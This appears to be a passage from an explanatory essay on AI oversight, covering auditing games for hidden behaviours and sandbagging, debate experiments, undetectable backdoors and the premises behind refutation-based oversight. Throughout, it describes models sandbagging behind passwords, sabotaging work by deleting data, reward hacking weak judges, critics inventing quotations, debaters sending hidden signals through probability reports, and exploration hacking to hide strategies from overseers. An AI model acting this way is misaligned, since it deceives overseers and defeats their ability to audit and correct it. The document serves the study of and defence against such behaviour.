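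AuditBench shows how much these rates depend on the way a model learned its hidden behaviour. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from sample conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to admit to it, by one of two methods. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model.

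With only ordinary chat, the agent named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most effective extra tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continued. Averaged over all tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

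Agents in AuditBench often failed to use the evidence they had. In one case, summaries of test conversations clearly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as it talked, but agents mistook this for flattery. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the agents never had to decide whether there was anything to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, in which auditors briefly train the suspect model on examples of an unwanted behaviour and observe how it learns. They therefore have to guess the behaviour first, and the method's error rates are unknown.

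### When the planter tries to mislead the inspector

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to distinguish models that sandbag, or hide an ability during tests, from clean ones. Two of the five models performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. One password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of the model's tools. The other three models were clean, but two of those had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument.

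The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three clean models was sandbagging, and the only model they would have deployed was a sandbagger. That model imitated a weaker model's answers so closely that its mistakes looked genuine.

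The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which brought them to two correct out of five. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. But the training also improved some clean models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether it was there.

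Saboteurs that make no effort to hide are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two clean ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. Given two hours to review the results, a researcher classified all five models correctly.

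The agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its own report. It had usually given the incriminating conversations high scores for concerning behaviour, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

### Debates with a weaker judge

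In most experiments on debate, the flaw is a wrong answer that the judge has to reject. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered questions about code and logic, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In consultancy, the strong model also argued for its answer. In debate, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could object. The table shows how much the judge's score rose when a critic took part. The score averages how well the judge recognised correct answers and how well it recognised wrong ones.

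| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In three of the five pairings of critic and judge, debate lowered the share of incorrect answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Because there were so few pairings, Elasky and colleagues offer only a hypothesis for why some succeeded: debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of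 just summarising them.

Debate can also provide the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge approved more and more of its answers while their accuracy fell. When a copy of the model acted as a critic, earning rewards for convincing the judge that answers were wrong, the judge stayed reliable much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

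Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The critic's objections had to be short, because without a word limit it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time by swaying the judge with length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules prevent it.

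People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people in several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would be right half the time, so debate mostly corrected false beliefs but did not make people reliable judges. The best result, 65.3%, came from groups whose members read the debate and then took a weighted vote.

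The AI judges started with much higher scores, which left less room for improvement. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Carro and colleagues conclude that results with human judges may not carry over to fully automated oversight.

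None of these experiments used obfuscated arguments like those in the 2020 human trials. In the mathematics and coding tasks, a capable critic could often find a real mistake.

### What a detection rate leaves out

A detection rate measures how often a particular inspector finds flaws planted in a particular way. Suppose the Microsoft scanner examined every published language model and correctly flagged 36. If all the backdoors were planted with the kind of poisoning used in the tests, the true number of backdoored models would be around 41. If another thousand models had backdoors that checked for digital signatures, the scanner might still flag the same 36. Flaws that nobody finds are missing from the count, and only the people who planted them know they exist.

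In nearly all these tests, researchers planted flaws without cryptography, by fine-tuning, poisoning or adding a few lines of code. They usually told the inspectors what kind of flaw to look for. The results can show that an inspector catches careless or ordinary sabotage, and which tools help, but they can't be extended to a planter who uses the constructions in the theorems.

Even a good detection rate is less useful when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, an inspector who catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models would raise about 57 false alarms for every backdoor caught.

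The rates can also be too pessimistic. Many of the inspectors in the 2025 studies were much weaker than current models, and the auditors in the sandbagging game ran out of time before they could apply their best method to every model. People who plant flaws also make mistakes that the theorems don't account for. Only its author could trigger the xz backdoor, but it was discovered because it slowed logins by half a second.

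## What the hardness results imply for oversight by refutation

If some flaws are infeasible to find, it may seem to follow that overseers can't trust any scheme in which an adversary searches an AI system's work for faults. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Some flaws exist that no efficient method can locate.
2. An AI system under oversight could produce them.
3. The refuter, meaning whoever searches for faults, has no advantage over whoever produced the flaw.
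4. The scheme accepts every output that nobody refutes.

If all four premises are true, an AI system can plant a flaw of this kind in its output and still get the output accepted. Developers can't do much about the first, but they can sometimes make one of the others false.

### Flaws that no efficient method can locate

The first premise rests on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist.

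Arguments about AI oversight often start from worst-case hardness. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment isn't solvable, partly because general verification is computationally hard. It cites a proof by Agarwal about checking whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. This is NP-hard for feed-forward networks (neural networks without loops) and undecidable for systems that can run any program. The paper concedes that these results don't make every restricted system hard to check. Because NP-hardness is a worst-case result, the hard networks might also be ones that nobody would ever train. The four-premise argument instead needs hard cases that somebody can produce on purpose or that training leads to.

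### Who could produce such a flaw

An AI system that writes software could deliberately plant a flaw like the payment backdoor. The backdoor takes a few lines of code and one hash computation, so any coding model could write it easily. Finding the input that triggers it would be infeasible, but a careful reader would still notice the hash comparison. The AI has no practical cryptographic way to hide that comparison, because nobody can yet use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) on a realistic program.

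The theorems on undetectable backdoors apply when a third party, such as a company that trains a model for a client, plants a flaw in the model. They don't show that a model could backdoor itself, because a model doesn't normally choose its own random numbers or edit its own weights. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make the signature-based backdoor survive gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, so the client can't count on further training to remove it. A third party who can only mislabel training examples is in a much weaker position, because by Kaneko's theorem a defender with enough labelled triggers can learn the same rule.

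Obfuscated arguments may arise without any intent to deceive. If training rewards a debater for winning, and arguments with an unfindable false step win more often, training will favour those arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to produce them in some settings, since they emerged in the trials with human debaters, though the evidence from those trials is weak. Barnes and Christiano also point to incorrect proofs that people believed for years, so even honest reasoning can contain errors that are hard to find. The cryptographic results show only that obfuscated arguments exist for certain questions, such as whether a large number has factors, and not how often they arise.

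### What could give the refuter an advantage

Four things might help a refuter, and their value depends on whether anyone knows where the flaw is.

| Possible advantage | A trigger that only the planter knows | A false step that nobody can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Being a copy of the planter | Helps if the copy also gets the secret | Doesn't help |
| Seeing the weights | Helps if the trigger, or the check for it, is readable there | Might show that the planter doesn't believe the conclusion |
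| Choosing the random numbers | Stops the planter from choosing a trigger in advance | Doesn't help |
| Asking follow-up questions | Helps if the answers conflict or reveal the secret | Doesn't help if the planter defends every step in the same way |

In some debate experiments, one model plays both sides. Kenton and colleagues trained a single set of weights both to solve problems and to criticise the solutions, so the critic had access to everything the solver had learned in training, but not to the solver's private reasoning. If an AI programmer picked a random 512-bit trigger for a backdoor in its private reasoning, a copy with identical weights would have no better chance of guessing the trigger than anyone else. If the overseer gave the copy that reasoning, one hash computation would be enough to expose the backdoor. The same applies to the collisions that only a model's trainer knows.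 Bogdanov and colleagues note that anyone with the secret pattern can demonstrate the collision by running the model twice.

Sharing secrets doesn't help in the debate about RSA-2048, because Alice has none to share. A copy of her with the same weights, private reasoning and memory of the debate would still have to factor the number to find the false step.

A refuter is also at a disadvantage if it has less computing time than the planter's intended reader. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. One version requires repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can skip to the result, while everyone else has to do the squarings in sequence. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that if such puzzles are secure, an altered model can produce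 harmful outputs that no filter below a certain running time can tell from innocent ones. For example, a filter that spends one second on each output can't solve a puzzle that takes an hour. Unlike with the hash trigger, a feasible amount of extra time would be enough.

**Seeing the weights.** An inspector who can read a model's weights may notice a signature check, but can't detect the cosine backdoor if lattice problems are hard. Access to the weights might also help a judge with an obfuscated argument. Alice knows her conclusion is wrong, even though she can't say which step is false, so a reliable method for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity would let the judge detect the dishonesty without locating the error. Current tools are far from that reliable, as the low success rates in auditing games show.

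**Choosing the random numbers.** Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to stop a trainer from hiding a backdoor in its random draw. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a similar protocol for debaters. Each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of its opponent. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.83 and 0.42 give 0.25. If either number is random and independent of the other, so is the result, and neither side can steer it.

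If a public lottery had supplied the stored value in the payment program, nobody would know a trigger, which would be nearly as good as removing the backdoor. The same precaution doesn't help with an argument, because a false conclusion misleads the judge whether or not anyone can find the false step. Controlling the random numbers also does little for a client who relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that case much harder and leave it open.

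In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, letting them cross-examine saved copies of each other extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be exponentially long. Cross-examination works by exposing contradictions, but in the RSA-2048 debate, Alice never contradicts herself. She says that every interval Bob asks about contains no factor. To refute her, Bob would have to ask about the one interval where this is false, and then keep choosing the right part of it.

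### Accepting or rejecting by default

The fourth premise is the easiest to change because it is a rule the overseer chooses. The 2018 debate rules accept arguments by default, while prover-estimator debate rejects them by default and so rejects some that are sound but fragile.

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 software changes, of which 900 are sound and 100 are flawed. It has robust arguments for 600 of the sound changes, only fragile ones for the other 300, and no robust argument for any of the flawed changes. A refuter can find the flaw in 60 of the flawed changes but not in the other 40.

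| Rule | Sound changes accepted | Flawed changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless somebody finds a flaw | 900 | 40 |
| Reject unless there is a robust argument | 600 | 0 |

If each sound change is worth one unit and each accepted flaw subtracts L units, accepting by default is worth 900 − 40L and rejecting by default is worth 600. Rejecting is therefore better when L is above 7.5. A mistake on a help page probably does less harm than that, and a backdoor in payment software does far more. If the system had robust arguments for only 100 of the sound changes, rejecting by default would be better only if L were above 20.

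These numbers would also shift as the system learned. A system rewarded for every accepted change could learn to make all 100 flaws hard to find, which would lower the threshold for rejecting by default from 7.5 to 3. An overseer who estimates the number of hidden flaws before training may therefore be too willing to accept unrefuted work.

The overseer could also pay experts to examine the 340 changes that have no robust argument and no known flaw. Experts who could always tell sound changes from flawed ones would recover 300 sound changes, so hiring them would be worthwhile if each examination cost less than about 0.88 units. But experts couldn't make this distinction when the flaws are infeasible to find.

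Rejecting by default is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If one of the changes fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, rejecting it leaves the hole open. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also points out that a protocol that returns no answer when the argument is fragile isn't very useful if a large share of the important questions depend on fragile arguments.

Neither rule catches a system that influences people without making a refutable claim. Holland and colleagues studied a debater that wins with acceptable claims while also conveying information unrelated to the question. In the version of doubly-efficient debate they analysed, the judge rejects an estimated probability only if its error reaches a threshold, which can be 1/600. A debater could therefore report 50.1% or 49.9% for a claim whose true probability is 50%. If it reported the same figure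 for a million such claims, and a random draw with that probability settled each one, about 501,000 or 499,000 would come out true. These totals are four standard deviations apart, so anyone who counted could tell which figure the debater had used. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, which reduces the debater's freedom to send such signals but doesn't eliminate it.

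### Whether training would find the refutation

Even if an efficient way to refute a false claim exists, debaters still have to learn it in training. Most theory of debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions and know only that the judge belongs to a given set. After each debate they hear the judge's verdict but never learn the right answer.

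One example shows how a refuter, Bob, can seem to play optimally without ever refuting anything. Alice answers a single yes-or-no question and chooses between two arguments. With the good argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says, but with the bad one, the judge agrees with Bob. Suppose Bob always agrees with Alice. If she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, which happens one time in four, she wins every round and never changes her mind. This Bob is still as good as any other when judged by how many rounds he might lose in the worst case, because an Alice with the right answer and the good argument would beat every Bob in every round. Counting only the losses Bob could have avoided fixes the problem. His best strategy is then to object every time, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

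In another example, this remedy isn't enough. One special question has an unknown answer, but the judge announces the answer after every debate, whatever the debaters say. There are also infinitely many numbered questions, all with the answer "no". For each numbered question, only one of two arguments survives Bob's objection, and Alice can't predict which. Cooperative debaters, who both want to find the right answers, make at most one mistake, because they say "no" to every numbered question and remember what the judge announced about the special one.

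An adversarial Alice cares only about winning. In the worst case, she loses half of the numbered debates whatever she does. Guessing at random on the special question doesn't make her worst case any worse, so guessing counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, she will go on getting it wrong about half the time forever.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that developers should explore cooperative debate. The example gives this conclusion only limited support. An adversarial Alice who remembered the announced answer would do equally well in the worst case and learn after one round. Optimal adversarial play therefore allows learning without guaranteeing it, and ordinary training, which rewards average performance, would probably correct such a simple mistake. Cooperative debate also assumes that both debaters want the right answer. If they shared a hidden aim, neither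 would have a reason to expose the other.

More worryingly, wrong verdicts can multiply the debaters' mistakes. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a set of possible judges for which debaters make at most d mistakes if all the verdicts are right. If k verdicts can be wrong, every debater may make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d.

For d = 10, the construction has one question and 40 possible arguments. Exactly one argument convinces the judge if the answer is "yes", and none does if it is "no". The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they know the answer after 20 rounds, and they make only ten mistakes in that time if they alternate their answers. Now suppose the judge can wrongly reject the convincing argument up to 100 times. The debaters then have to try each argument 101 times before they can rule it out, which takes 2,020 rounds, and they can only guess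 in the meantime. Lechner and colleagues' proof gives an average of about 1,000 mistakes over 4,000 rounds for any learner. Wrong verdicts in at most 2.5% of rounds thus lead to wrong answers in about 25%. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each round, 100 wrong labels would add only about 100 mistakes, plus smaller terms.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that cooperative debaters never need to make more than 16kd mistakes on average, which limits the damage. The bad case requires errors that always hit the one decisive argument, and debaters with no other information about the judge. A language model starts with a lot of information about how people judge arguments, which leaves far fewer possible judges to consider. But human errors aren't random either, and a judge who consistently dismisses one type of sound objection would teach the refuter to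 stop making it.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some evidence that learning to refute is harder than learning to spot errors. They gave a critic fixed solutions to mathematics problems and trained it using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

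A model might also deliberately avoid finding good refutations. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a particular counterargument, in order to hide it from its overseers. The safety case sketch suggests training Bob further while holding Alice fixed. If her rewards hardly fall, Bob probably had no good refutations left to find. But her rewards would also stay about the same if she were using arguments that no efficient Bob could refute, so the test can't show that her answers are correct. The sketch calls the lack of reliable guarantees against exploration hacking a major gap.

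### How the premises apply to four schemes

The argument works against the 2018 debate rules but fails against later rules that reject fragile arguments, because the later guarantees don't require Bob to locate a flaw. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, he needs no advantage over Alice. The later rules still depend on accurate judges and successful training.

Developers train critique models to point out errors for a human or AI judge. If the judge approves whatever the critic can't fault, all four premises can hold. Developers can weaken the third premise by giving the critic the author's private reasoning and enough time to use it. They can't have the judge reject whatever the critic attacks, because critics may invent errors. In one of Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the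 problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

In red-teaming, people or AI systems try to make a model misbehave before its release. They usually have only black-box access, so they can't find the signature-based backdoor if one-way functions exist. Rejecting by default isn't practical here, because no number of failed attacks would prove the model safe. Developers can instead limit what the model can do after release, or check inputs as they arrive. The argument is weaker when developers trained the model themselves and nobody else could have planted anything, but the red team still has to find problems that arose in training.

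For audits of weights, the second premise matters most. An auditor who receives a finished model from an untrusted company may be unable to detect a backdoor, although the white-box theorems cover only a few kinds of network. An auditor who works for the developer can have the training data, the random numbers and a record of every change to the weights, and can rule out tampering with the random draw by recomputing it. That check doesn't rule out flaws in the data, or objectives that the model acquired in training without anyone planting them. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't show that such objectives are infeasible to find, but no theorem guarantees that an auditor will find them.
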